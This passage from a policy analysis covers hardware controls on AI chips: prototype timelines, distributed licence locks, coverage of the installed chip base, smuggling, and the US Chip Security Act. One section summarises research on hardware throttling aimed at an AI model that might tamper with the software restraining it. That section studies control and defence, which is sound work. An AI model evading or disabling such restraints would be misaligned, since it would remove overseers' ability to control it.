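The flexHEG memo of August 2024 forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a consolidated research effort. It rated the components at TRL 2 to 6 and set a target of at least TRL 7 for all of them, which roughly means a prototype that works in realistic conditions.

Progress was quick at first. In November 2024 a team demonstrated an early prototype, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute provided about $4 million, according to the blog Forecasting AI Futures. Work then appears to have stalled. When the blog post appeared, around the start of 2026, flexHEG devices were not ready for deployment and no flexHEG project was active. The blog is the only source for these events, though its author had put questions to Evan Miyazono, whom the 2025 flexHEG report thanks for his comments.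 Ansari's April 2026 rating puts the design at TRL 2 or 3, which broadly supports this account.

The forecast was wrong if it meant TRL 7. On a generous reading, the 2024 demonstration could count as a prototype, but it came so early that the memo's forecast for the end of 2025 is very unlikely to have referred to it.

The forecast's condition was not met either. Four million dollars is very little for a project involving new processors, enclosures and software, and no chip company led it. The missed forecast is therefore better evidence about funding than about how hard the engineering is. Sandia's advanced nuclear locks of 1965 also stalled because they had no customer.

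### Missing the design freeze

A control built into a chip has to fit the manufacturer's schedule. Engineers decide what a new chip will do, write its logic and test it in simulation. They then lay out its billions of transistors and send the design to a factory. The first samples come back months later and need more testing before mass production can start.

At some point in this process, managers freeze the design. Adding a feature after that would mean repeating much of the layout and testing, which would delay the whole product, so the feature normally waits for the next chip.

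Suppose a company freezes a chip design every second January and starts selling each chip 18 months later. A lock that is ready in December 2027 makes the January 2028 freeze and goes on sale in mid-2029. A lock that is ready in February 2028 has to wait for the January 2030 freeze and goes on sale in mid-2031. Finishing the lock two months later delays its sale by two years, and in the meantime the company sells a whole generation of chips without it.

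Nvidia introduces a new data-centre chip design about every one to two years, according to Forecasting AI Futures, so missing one design freeze would delay a control by roughly that long. On a two-year cycle, that delay could account for most of the gap between the low and high ends of the CNAS range.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in hardware. When Nvidia's mining limit failed, the company could release a new driver, but a faulty circuit stays in the chip for life and might stop honest owners from using what they paid for. Engineers therefore have to test a hardware lock more thoroughly before the freeze, which makes the freeze date harder to meet.

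O'Gara and colleagues conclude that research on such controls cannot wait until a danger appears. Manufacturers can reduce the risk of missing a chip's design freeze by including a general-purpose security processor early and setting the rules later in firmware. CNAS's security module and the guarantee processor both work this way. The chip could then go ahead even if lawmakers had not agreed on the rules by the freeze.

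### Thousands of locks on one chip

With a single security module, an attacker has only one part of the chip to defeat. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across the chip. Each controls a simple but necessary operation, such as sending a piece of data left or right. If most of the blocks stay locked, the chip's results are useless. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits without damaging the working parts beside them.

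Each block has its own allowance, which is zero when the chip starts up. The block generates a random number and sends it to the licence issuer. If the issuer approves, it signs the number and returns it, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops at zero. The block will stop even if a smuggler has disconnected the chip from the internet, because it doesn't need to receive an "off" signal.

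The blocks would take up little space. Petrie puts each one at less than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add defences against someone who measures the chip's power use or disturbs its power supply. Even at four times that size, the blocks would use only about 2 per cent of the chip's transistors. Ansari's objection matters more for the design work, because the defences are difficult to get right.

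Petrie also wants several kinds of block on each chip, so that one mathematical discovery could not open them all. One kind uses no cryptography. The chip and the licensing authority share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must include 50 of them, chosen at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper has seen at most half of the bits and so has to guess about 25 of the next 50. If the block accepts one guess a second, trying all of the roughly 34 million possibilities takes about a year.

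The public key that checks licences is built into the circuit, so the chip holds no secret to steal, but nobody can replace the key. If someone destroyed every copy of the matching private key, the chips would stop working permanently. In nuclear planning, this would be a failure of "always". To prevent it, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups of the private key in several places. Each licence would last for days so that owners could keep using their chips during a network failure.

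Petrie gives no date for the design. The closest published figure is the 2024 paper's two to four years for a hardware licence in general. Thousands of blocks would probably take longer than one module, because designers would have to fit them among the parts that do the chip's main work, and a firmware update could not add them to a chip already made.

### Slowing down the model itself

Most of these designs guard against misuse by the chip's holder. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, July 2026), a paper from Princeton University, also treats the AI model as a possible attacker. A model with wide access to a computer might change the software meant to restrain it, so the paper's design puts the restraint in circuits that no software can reach. These circuits slow the chip down without stopping it.

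A chip running a language model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece and spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Ma and Forzani tested limits on the chip's cache, a fast memory that all its cores share, and on the smaller memory inside each core. They chose four:

| Limit at its strictest setting | Performance lost while reading the prompt | Performance lost while writing the answer |
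|---|---|---|
| Cache size cut to one-eighth | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay increased eightfold | 3% | 80% |
| Cache output rate cut to one-eighth | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside each core cut to one-eighth | 63% | 17% |

None of the four greatly slows both stages, so an operator would need to combine at least two. Slowing the clock of the chip's internal network affects both stages, by 87 and 59 per cent. GPUs already have circuits for changing clock speeds, so this cruder method might be quicker to build, but it would also slow every other program on the chip.

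Each of the four limits needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits, a negligible number on a modern chip. They reuse methods that processor designers know well, which should shorten the engineering. The slowest takes full effect after about 80,000 clock cycles. The paper converts this to about 50 milliseconds, which would be fast enough, but at the A100's clock speed it is closer to 57 microseconds.

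Ma and Forzani ran all of these tests in a simulation of an A100. They have not built the circuits and give no estimate of how long that would take. A manufacturer would have to build them into a new chip, so the circuits would also have to be ready before that chip's design is frozen.

Knowing when to use the circuits is the harder problem. They slow the chip on command, but they cannot detect whether the model is doing anything wrong. An outside authority could send a signed command, using the same kind of cryptography as Petrie's security blocks, but it would first have to notice the misbehaviour. Alternatively, a detector on the chip could recognise misbehaviour from the model's internal activity. That would require a much better understanding of how models work, and nobody can predict when that will come.

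At the strictest settings, a model would take about five times as long to do the same work. Ma and Forzani argue that this would give people time to investigate, or push the operator towards a weaker model. The extra time could help if an AI system was spending days breaking into a network and someone was watching, but it would help little if the system only had to send out one stolen password.

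## From the first controlled chip to most of the installed base

The invented laser cutters took nine years to reach nine-tenths coverage because owners replaced only a tenth of a fixed stock each year. AI chips would get there faster because manufacturers sell far more computing power each year than the year before, so new chips soon supply most of the total even if owners keep every old chip running. At present growth rates, a lock in every new chip would cover nine-tenths of the world's AI computing power in a little over two years. If some manufacturers left the lock out, reaching that level would take longer or never happen.

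### The coverage formula

The stock of chips is better measured by computing power than by number, because a simple count would treat a chip from 2022 and a much faster one from 2026 as equal. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, measures computing power in H100-equivalents. A chip's value is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100.

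Suppose the stock grows at a rate g and owners retire old chips at a rate d. Manufacturers must ship enough to replace the retired chips and to provide the growth, so a year's shipments come to (g + d) times the stock. If a fraction c of shipments has the control, the controlled share s moves towards c, quickly at first and then more slowly as the gap closes:

rate of change of s = (g + d) × (c − s)

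If no chips have the control at the start, the share after t years is

s = c × (1 − e^(−(g + d)t))

where e is about 2.718. Both rates are continuous, like interest that compounds at every moment, so a stock that doubles every T years has g = 0.693 ÷ T. The formula assumes that owners retire controlled and uncontrolled chips at the same rate. They would probably retire the oldest first, which would make coverage slightly faster.

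When every new chip has the control, c is 1 and the share reaches nine-tenths after 2.30 ÷ (g + d) years. A retirement rate, d, of 0.2 a year implies an average chip life of five years. At that rate, if computing power doubles every ten months, g is 0.83 and the share reaches nine-tenths after 2.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 2.2 years. If computing power doubles every 24 months, g is 0.35 and it takes about 4.2 years.

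### What current growth implies

The ten-month doubling time was Epoch AI's 2025 figure for the stock of Nvidia chips alone. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which has newer data covering all the main makers, reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. The formula uses growth in the stock rather than in sales, but the stock will come to grow at the same rate if sales keep growing steadily. Computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year, which suggests the two rates are already close.

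AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about rapid AI progress, projected that the stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year until December 2027. The table shows the formula's results for these rates, with c = 1 and d = 0.2.

| Growth rate | Growth per year | Years to nine-tenths coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, fitted to sales from 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 1.7 |
| Epoch AI, sales since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.1 |
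| AI 2027 forecast | 2.25 times | 2.3 |
| Doubling every 24 months, for comparison | 1.4 times | 4.2 |

The retirement rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, and notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years but its exact lifespan is disputed. The uncertainty matters little at present growth rates, since nine-tenths coverage would take 2.5 years instead of 2.1 if owners never retired a chip. It matters much more if growth slows. With a 24-month doubling time and no retirements, the same coverage would take 6.6 years.

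Growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Nvidia's last change of generation can be used to check the formula. The company began selling its Blackwell chips in late 2024, while it was still selling the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates imply that Blackwell made up 41 per cent of the computing power Nvidia sold in Blackwell's first quarter on the market and 95 per cent in its fourth. If every Blackwell chip had contained a lock, then by late October 2025, about a year after the first sales, chips with locks would have accounted for 56 per cent of the computing power in all the Nvidia chips sold since 2022.

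The formula also gives 56 per cent if c is 0.81, Blackwell's share of sales over the whole period, and the other rates are today's. The match is partly luck, because Nvidia's stock was growing faster than 2.5 times a year, which offset the absence of retirements from Epoch AI's figures. Blackwell's spread still shows that a change of generation can have most of its effect within about a year. A control that spread through new sales at Blackwell's pace until it was in every new chip would reach nine-tenths of the installed base about four months later than one that was in every new chip from the first day.

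Blackwells make up a smaller share of the Nvidia chips sold since 2022 than of those chips' total computing power, because each one has about two and a half times the rated speed of an H100. By number, they are only 27 per cent. Computing power is the better measure if the worry is a very large training run, but an inspector trying to account for every chip would have most of their work in the other 73 per cent.

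According to Ansari, CNAS estimated that "sufficiently widespread deployment" would take four years once the engineering is done. At the present growth rate, the formula gives 99 per cent coverage after four years. Coverage of only 90 per cent by then would imply that computing power doubles about every 22 months, or that some manufacturers leave the control out. The two figures need not conflict, since CNAS may have had a higher threshold in mind or expected slower growth. But for 90 per cent of computing power, four years now looks cautious.

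### The old chips keep running

The share of uncontrolled chips can shrink while their number stays large. With a retirement rate of 0.2 per year, about two-thirds of them are still in use after two years (e^(−0.4) = 0.67). Their share falls to about a tenth mainly because manufacturers add so many new chips.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If every chip sold from January 2026 had contained a lock, about 13 million H100-equivalents without one would still be running in January 2028. That is more than three times the computing power OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had at the end of 2025, which was fewer than four million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's best guess. The older chips would, however, be slower than new ones and use more electricity for the same work.

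If growth continues at the same rate, starting later does not change how long it takes to control nine-tenths of the installed base, but it leaves more uncontrolled computing power at that point. A regulator who looked only at the percentage would miss this difference. If the stock grows 2.5 times in 2026 and the locks start in January 2027, about 33 million H100-equivalents remain uncontrolled after two years, compared with 13 million if the locks had started a year earlier.

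Coverage also cannot rise above c, however long the regulator waits. Nvidia's chips make up just over 60 per cent of total computing power in Epoch AI's sales data, so if Nvidia kept that share and was the only company to add a lock, coverage would level off at about 60 per cent. Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips, account for much of the rest. Epoch AI puts shipments of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 units, or two million H100-equivalents. To cover 90 per cent of the world's computing power, a mandate would have to apply to several manufacturers, each with its own schedule for freezing designs.

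### Which existing chips software can reach

Adding a control to existing chips through a software update would shorten the wait. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring data-centre chips, gives some idea of which chips such an update could reach. On each server, the owner installs a small program that sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program cannot change the server's settings, so Fleet Intelligence reports on chips but does not control their use.

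On some chips it also provides attestation. A separate Nvidia service compares the chip's signed measurements with reference values produced when Nvidia built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. Owners can run this check daily or on demand.

NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but that attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The sales figures below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for 2022 to late October 2025.

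| Nvidia generation | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Monitoring | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere (2022 onwards) | 1.0 million | 0.3 million | No | No |
| Hopper | 5.9 million | 4.6 million | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | 2.5 million | 6.4 million | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | None yet | None yet | Yes | Yes |

Hopper was the most numerous generation in late 2025. Its owners can send readings to Nvidia's monitoring service, but they cannot use the service to prove that the readings come from a genuine, unaltered chip. About 1.5 million of these chips were H20s, a slower model that Nvidia designed for China to comply with earlier export rules, and their owners are unlikely to volunteer for an American monitoring service.

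Nvidia gives no reason for leaving Hopper out of attestation. Hopper's hardware may already be sufficient, since Petrie inferred that the H100 has the parts a firmware licence needs. If so, Nvidia could extend attestation or add a licence check to Hopper chips without replacing them. Fleet Intelligence does not support Ampere at all, so it is safer to assume that owners will keep using those chips without a control until they retire them.

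The formula shows how much a software update could save. A share of the stock that gets the control on the first day counts as a head start, and new shipments only have to close the remaining gap. With the mix of chips in use in late 2025 and present growth rates, the results are:

| Existing chips that get the control on the first day | Share covered at the start | Years to nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
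| None | 0% | 2.1 |
| Every Blackwell | 35% | 1.7 |
| Every Blackwell and Hopper | 61% | 1.2 |

These are best cases because they assume that every owner installs the update and every new chip from any maker has the control. An update that reached all the Blackwells and Hoppers would save almost a year. It would also add the control to much of the old stock, which would otherwise keep running without it however fast new chips sold.

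### How much Fleet Intelligence covers

Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that Fleet Intelligence was monitoring more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). That is a little over 1 per cent of the about 8.5 million Hopper and Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by late October 2025. If Nvidia kept selling roughly a million chips a quarter, as it did in the third quarter of 2025, it had sold more than 12 million by November 2026, and the share was under 1 per cent.

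Fleet Intelligence became generally available only in 2026, and joining has been voluntary, so a low figure is not surprising. But Nvidia says it designed the service using lessons from its own fleet of "hundreds of thousands of GPUs", so the service may cover fewer chips than Nvidia itself operates.

Nvidia now plans to make the service compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. That will raise the number of monitored chips, but even if every neocloud outside the United States and China complied, the rule would reach well under a fifth of the world's AI computing power. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves 18 per cent for everywhere else. Neoclouds own only part of that 18 per cent, because Amazon, Google, Meta,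 Microsoft and Oracle also have data centres in many countries. Epoch AI estimates that these five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and a third of China's. The report combines two estimates. One starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing from legitimate supply chains, and assumes they are about a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each is likely to sell.

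Both methods rely on guesses about unobserved trade, and the 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Data Insights*, Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

How much smuggling reduces coverage depends on the kind of control. A smuggler can decline to install a monitoring agent or a firmware update, so chips that have already reached China illegally will probably stay uncontrolled. An operating licence built into new chips would still be there after they crossed the border, so smuggling would have little effect on c unless buyers could bypass the licence. The 660,000 H100-equivalents already in China would remain a problem for years, but at present growth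 rates they would be less than 1 per cent of the world's stock by the end of 2027.

A control that needs the holder's cooperation would keep losing chips to smuggling. In Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggled computing power roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, so it has grown at least as fast as the market as a whole.

### Chinese accelerators

American law cannot require a lock in chips that Chinese companies design and sell in China. The main examples are Huawei's Ascend chips, which made up about 4 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's sales estimates for the first three quarters of 2025. Even if every other maker complied with a mandate, c would be about 0.96.

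Huawei does not publish its sales, but *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that it sold about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. The figures in its sources range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000, which may include only chips made entirely in China, to about 805,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Huawei is the only Chinese maker in the database, so the true Chinese share is probably somewhat higher than this estimate implies.

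The table shows how chips outside the control affect the timetable at present growth rates. The last two rows apply to a control that smugglers can avoid or break.

| Chips outside the control | c | Years to nine-tenths coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.1 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.96 | 2.5 |
| Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips, central estimate | 0.93 | 3.1 |
| Chinese-made chips and smuggled chips, high estimate | 0.88 | Never |

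A few percentage points make a large difference because c is close to the nine-tenths threshold. Chinese-made chips alone delay coverage by about five months. If the high estimate for smuggling is added, coverage never reaches nine-tenths.

China's share of production could rise or fall. Huawei reportedly planned to double output of its newest chip in 2026, but that would still be slower than the growth of the world market. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also found that after Washington tightened export controls on the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. If locks made American chips less attractive abroad, Chinese makers could gain customers in other countries too.

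The result also changes if the mandate covers only exports, as Huizenga's text does. About 28 per cent of AI computing power is outside the United States, and Huawei's 4 per cent of the world total is roughly a seventh of that. An export rule could eventually cover every American-designed chip sold abroad, but those chips would make up less than nine-tenths of the computing power outside the United States and at most about a quarter of the world's.

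## Law, trade and industry resistance: the path to a mandate for AI chips

The Chip Security Act, an export rule that could eventually cover a quarter of the world's AI computing power, is not yet law. It would require a way to check that American AI chips sold abroad have not gone to China or another prohibited destination. By 4 December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, but they had not published the final text and Congress had not passed the bill. Congress has hardly begun to consider a law that would make a diverted chip stop working.

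### When the clock starts

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that sales of the most advanced AI chips to China would need a licence. Officials plainly saw a danger in Chinese use of the chips. But the rule restricted who could buy a chip and required no control in the chip itself that would still work after a resale. During 2023 journalists found dealers in China offering restricted Nvidia chips for sale, and their reports count as outside warnings.

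In October 2023 the department responded by extending its licence requirements to dozens of other countries through which chips could reach China and by asking for hardware-based solutions. October 2023 is therefore a better recognition date for diversion than October 2022, the earliest defensible date, which would add a year to every lag.

The US government first tied chip exports to location checks in January 2025, in a rule the Biden administration issued days before leaving office. Foreign data-centre operators that wanted one kind of bulk authorisation had to be able to prove that their chips had stayed in the approved country. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Commerce Department named timed location checks as one acceptable form of proof. In May 2025, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced it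 would not enforce them.

### Almost nineteen months in Congress

Two days after that announcement, on 15 May 2025, Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in the House with Bill Foster and six other members. The eight sponsors were four Republicans and four Democrats. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, led a matching bill in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), a campaign group that supports the Act.

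The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill supported the Trump administration's plan for AI and had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback. The vote was not binding, however, and the sponsors then tried to attach the Act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

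Huizenga offered his version for the House defence bill in June. In July the managers of the Senate's defence bill were preparing to include the Act in their package of changes, according to a news item reproduced by Senator Jim Banks' office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). The package also contained the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling China the machines that make chips. By November the Senate's bill contained all three. The administration had discussed them with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

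A measure in one chamber's defence bill can still be dropped when leaders of both parties negotiate a single text from the House and Senate versions. In 2025 Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to use the bill to give American buyers first claim on AI chips, but Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got the measure removed. The Chip Security Act reached the same stage in late 2026 and survived. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December, and people familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little.

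### What exporters would have to do

The final text is unpublished, so the best guide to its details is the amendment that Huizenga offered in June. From enactment, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to complete a study recommending suitable mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule, and one year to issue the final rule and bring the requirement into force. If President Trump signed the Act at the end of December 2026, those deadlines would fall in late July, late September and December 2027.

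The rule could require only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act became law. Unlike under the Clean Air Act's technology-forcing approach, the government could not use the deadline to make manufacturers invent something. The department could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a buyer in Malaysia might face stricter checks than one in Norway.

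The sponsors had asked for more at first. In Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger with no legal training compares the bill as introduced with the version the committee passed. Adding the June amendment shows that it became weaker twice:

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanism for every exported AI chip | Location verification, within 180 days | A choice that includes audits, within one year, as far as practicable | The same choice, within one year, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support |
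| Duty to tell the government about failed checks | Within 180 days | Within one year | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Order to adopt stronger mechanisms, if Commerce finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional | Optional |

Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That may be right, but the one-year deadline was already in a House Rules Committee (2025) draft dated 29 August 2025, seven months before the industry's main trade group publicly opposed the bill. Any pressure that produced it must have been private and early. The longer deadline matters because, at present growth rates, the world's AI computing power increases by nearly 60 per cent in six months, and exporters could ship their share of that increase without any new check.

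The June text lets the department choose among several mechanisms. One is a periodic audit, in which somebody visits the approved site and counts the chips. Another is a periodic attestation, which here means a company's formal statement that all the chips are accounted for, not a signed message from a chip. An American company could make this statement about data centres it runs abroad if it could show that it had continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. A third is a location signal from the chip, timed by a trusted server.

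None of these measures stops a chip from working. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips, and an auditor checks their serial numbers every six months. If the company sells 2,000 of them to a buyer in China the day after a visit, nobody may notice for almost six months. The government can then prosecute the company or refuse it further licences, but the chips will keep running in China. Daily location signals would show much sooner that the chips had moved, which might help investigators trace them, but the signals wouldn't shut them down.

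Audits also depend on the owner letting the auditor in and not knowing when to expect a visit. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise inspections, so an owner could prepare for them. Access can also be a problem. Nvidia's general counsel stopped sales to Megaspeed, the Singaporean customer suspected of diverting chips, after some attempts to inspect shipments had failed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Huang had earlier said Nvidia had counted every one of its GPUs at Megaspeed. Both claims could be true, on different dates, but a count on one day is weak evidence of where the chips will be the next.

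The June text does not direct the department to require an off switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip, but it does not ban either. It also preserves the department's other powers under export law. The later studies must consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips, which could include a lock. The first study would be due at the end of 2028 and any resulting order up to two years later, so this route might not produce a requirement for a lock until the end of 2030, if at all.

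The commerce secretary could also waive any requirement after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that the department's existing powers had failed to deal with competing foreign chips that the rule did not cover. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. These conditions are demanding, but the secretary judges whether they are met, so companies that lose the argument in Congress could still press the department for a waiver.

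The administrative change would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the department would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. This figure does not measure the cost to exporters. Most of the burden falls on companies that already need an export licence, and the budget office does not count new licence conditions as costs imposed on the private sector.

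### Nvidia's software, from optional to compulsory

Nvidia moved towards tracking before Congress required it to. In December 2025 it announced the monitoring software that became Fleet Intelligence, which estimates a chip's location partly from network delays. Customers could choose whether to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since an operator hiding smuggled chips could decline to install it.

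Nvidia emphasised at the launch that the software could only monitor chips. The software is open source, so customers can inspect what it does. If Nvidia saw one of its chips come online in a prohibited country, it could report the chip to the government but could not disable it. Jacobs describes this as a deliberate choice to avoid fears of back doors and off switches controlled by the manufacturer.

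The software went on general release in May 2026. Nvidia then began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that enrolment was otherwise still voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

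On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that all neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that they could prove their chips' locations in Commerce Department audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not specify how it would verify locations during the audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures either. The requirement has some force because Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer, but it is less definite than a rule with a start date and a fine.

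As with the phone locks, acceptance comes more easily when the user gets something in return, and at least one seller expects to cooperate in the hope of getting licences. Richard Rudometkin, who runs sales at International Computer Concepts, an American firm with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new American export rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and that his company would certainly adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped them get approval. The June amendment allows for a similar bargain, because it asks the department whether chips with mechanisms could go to more countries.

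TecnoAndroid points out that location is also only part of the problem, because a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. A location signal could not detect such a rental, because the chip would be where its owner had promised to keep it. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses such rentals by requiring licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

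### Is tracking feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chip companies, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster, by contrast, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips. He did not ask them why Nvidia had not adopted such tools voluntarily. Foster wants the bill to pass and has no written record of the conversation, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But Nvidia had already released software that could do much of this tracking, and less than three weeks after Foster's interview, the company told foreign neoclouds to use it.

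The association could reasonably call tracking "untested". In March 2026 Fleet Intelligence was not yet on general release, and even now its performance with willing customers does not show that it could catch a smuggler who tampered with the server. The claim that tracking might be infeasible is much weaker. It had more force against the bill as introduced in May 2025, which required location verification for every exported AI chip. But the version that the House committee passed in March 2026 also accepted audits, and auditors have long counted expensive equipment. The June text also limits the department to techniques that already work, which almost entirely removes the objection but leaves out stronger techniques.

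### Back doors and surveillance

Chinese officials have objected to the chips as well as to the export rules. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. A year later Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

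Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors, off switches or spyware. It also argued that they never should, because hackers would try to use any switch that the manufacturer could, and it cited the Clipper chip as an example. This position is convenient for a company that sells to governments all over the world, but the security argument does not depend on Nvidia's motives. A flaw in a shared off switch could put thousands of data centres at risk at once.

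The argument has much less force against the Chip Security Act. A timed location reply does not let anyone stop a chip, and an audit adds nothing to the chip. The June text also says that it does not direct the department to require a mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's security. Chinese officials could answer that Foster has already promised a bill that would require a licence before an advanced chip could operate. The argument would be strong against that bill. When a supplier's network stopped serving Ukrainian drone crews in October 2026, they could do little about it, even though they were lawful users.

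Tracking also raises privacy concerns. Fleet Intelligence records how hard a chip is working and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, neither of which is needed for a simple location check. An outsider with those readings for a whole data centre could learn a good deal about the owner's business. The June amendment directs the department to prioritise reducing confidentiality and security risks when it designs stronger mechanisms, and to allow for countries whose laws require data to stay within their borders.

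The same amendment would let the department keep a record of where every exported AI chip is and who is using it. Rehman would make this record compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That is a sensible use, but it is already a second purpose for the data, which would give people worried about surveillance a reason for concern.

### Lost sales

Nvidia's oldest argument against export controls is that they help Huawei: if American chips cannot be sold in China, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to grow and improve its products. The Business Times comment article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls this the strongest remaining argument against stricter rules.

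This is an argument against banning sales, as the AI Overwatch Act would do for the best chips. Tracking could have the opposite effect, since a government that can check where chips go has less reason to forbid their export. Nvidia also had less to lose in China by late 2026. It had told investors to expect no revenue there, although according to Eastland it had sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October.

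The Act could still reduce sales in other countries somewhat. The budget office expects the department to refuse more licences, and honest buyers who dislike monitoring might choose Chinese chips without it. No one has published an estimate of how many would, but the June amendment requires the department to assess competition from foreign chips every year, which would provide some evidence on which to base the waiver.

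### What moved Congress and Nvidia

Prosecutors gave the Act's supporters evidence that chips were being smuggled. In August 2025 the Justice Department charged two people in California with shipping advanced Nvidia chips to China without licences. In December it announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of them. Nvidia presented its location software the same month. Nobody has shown that the announcement prompted Nvidia's presentation, and the software must have been in development for some time, but the cases made it harder to defend having no way to look for missing chips.

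C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, linked a larger sum, $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware. That figure covers everything Megaspeed bought and does not show how much, if any, went to China.

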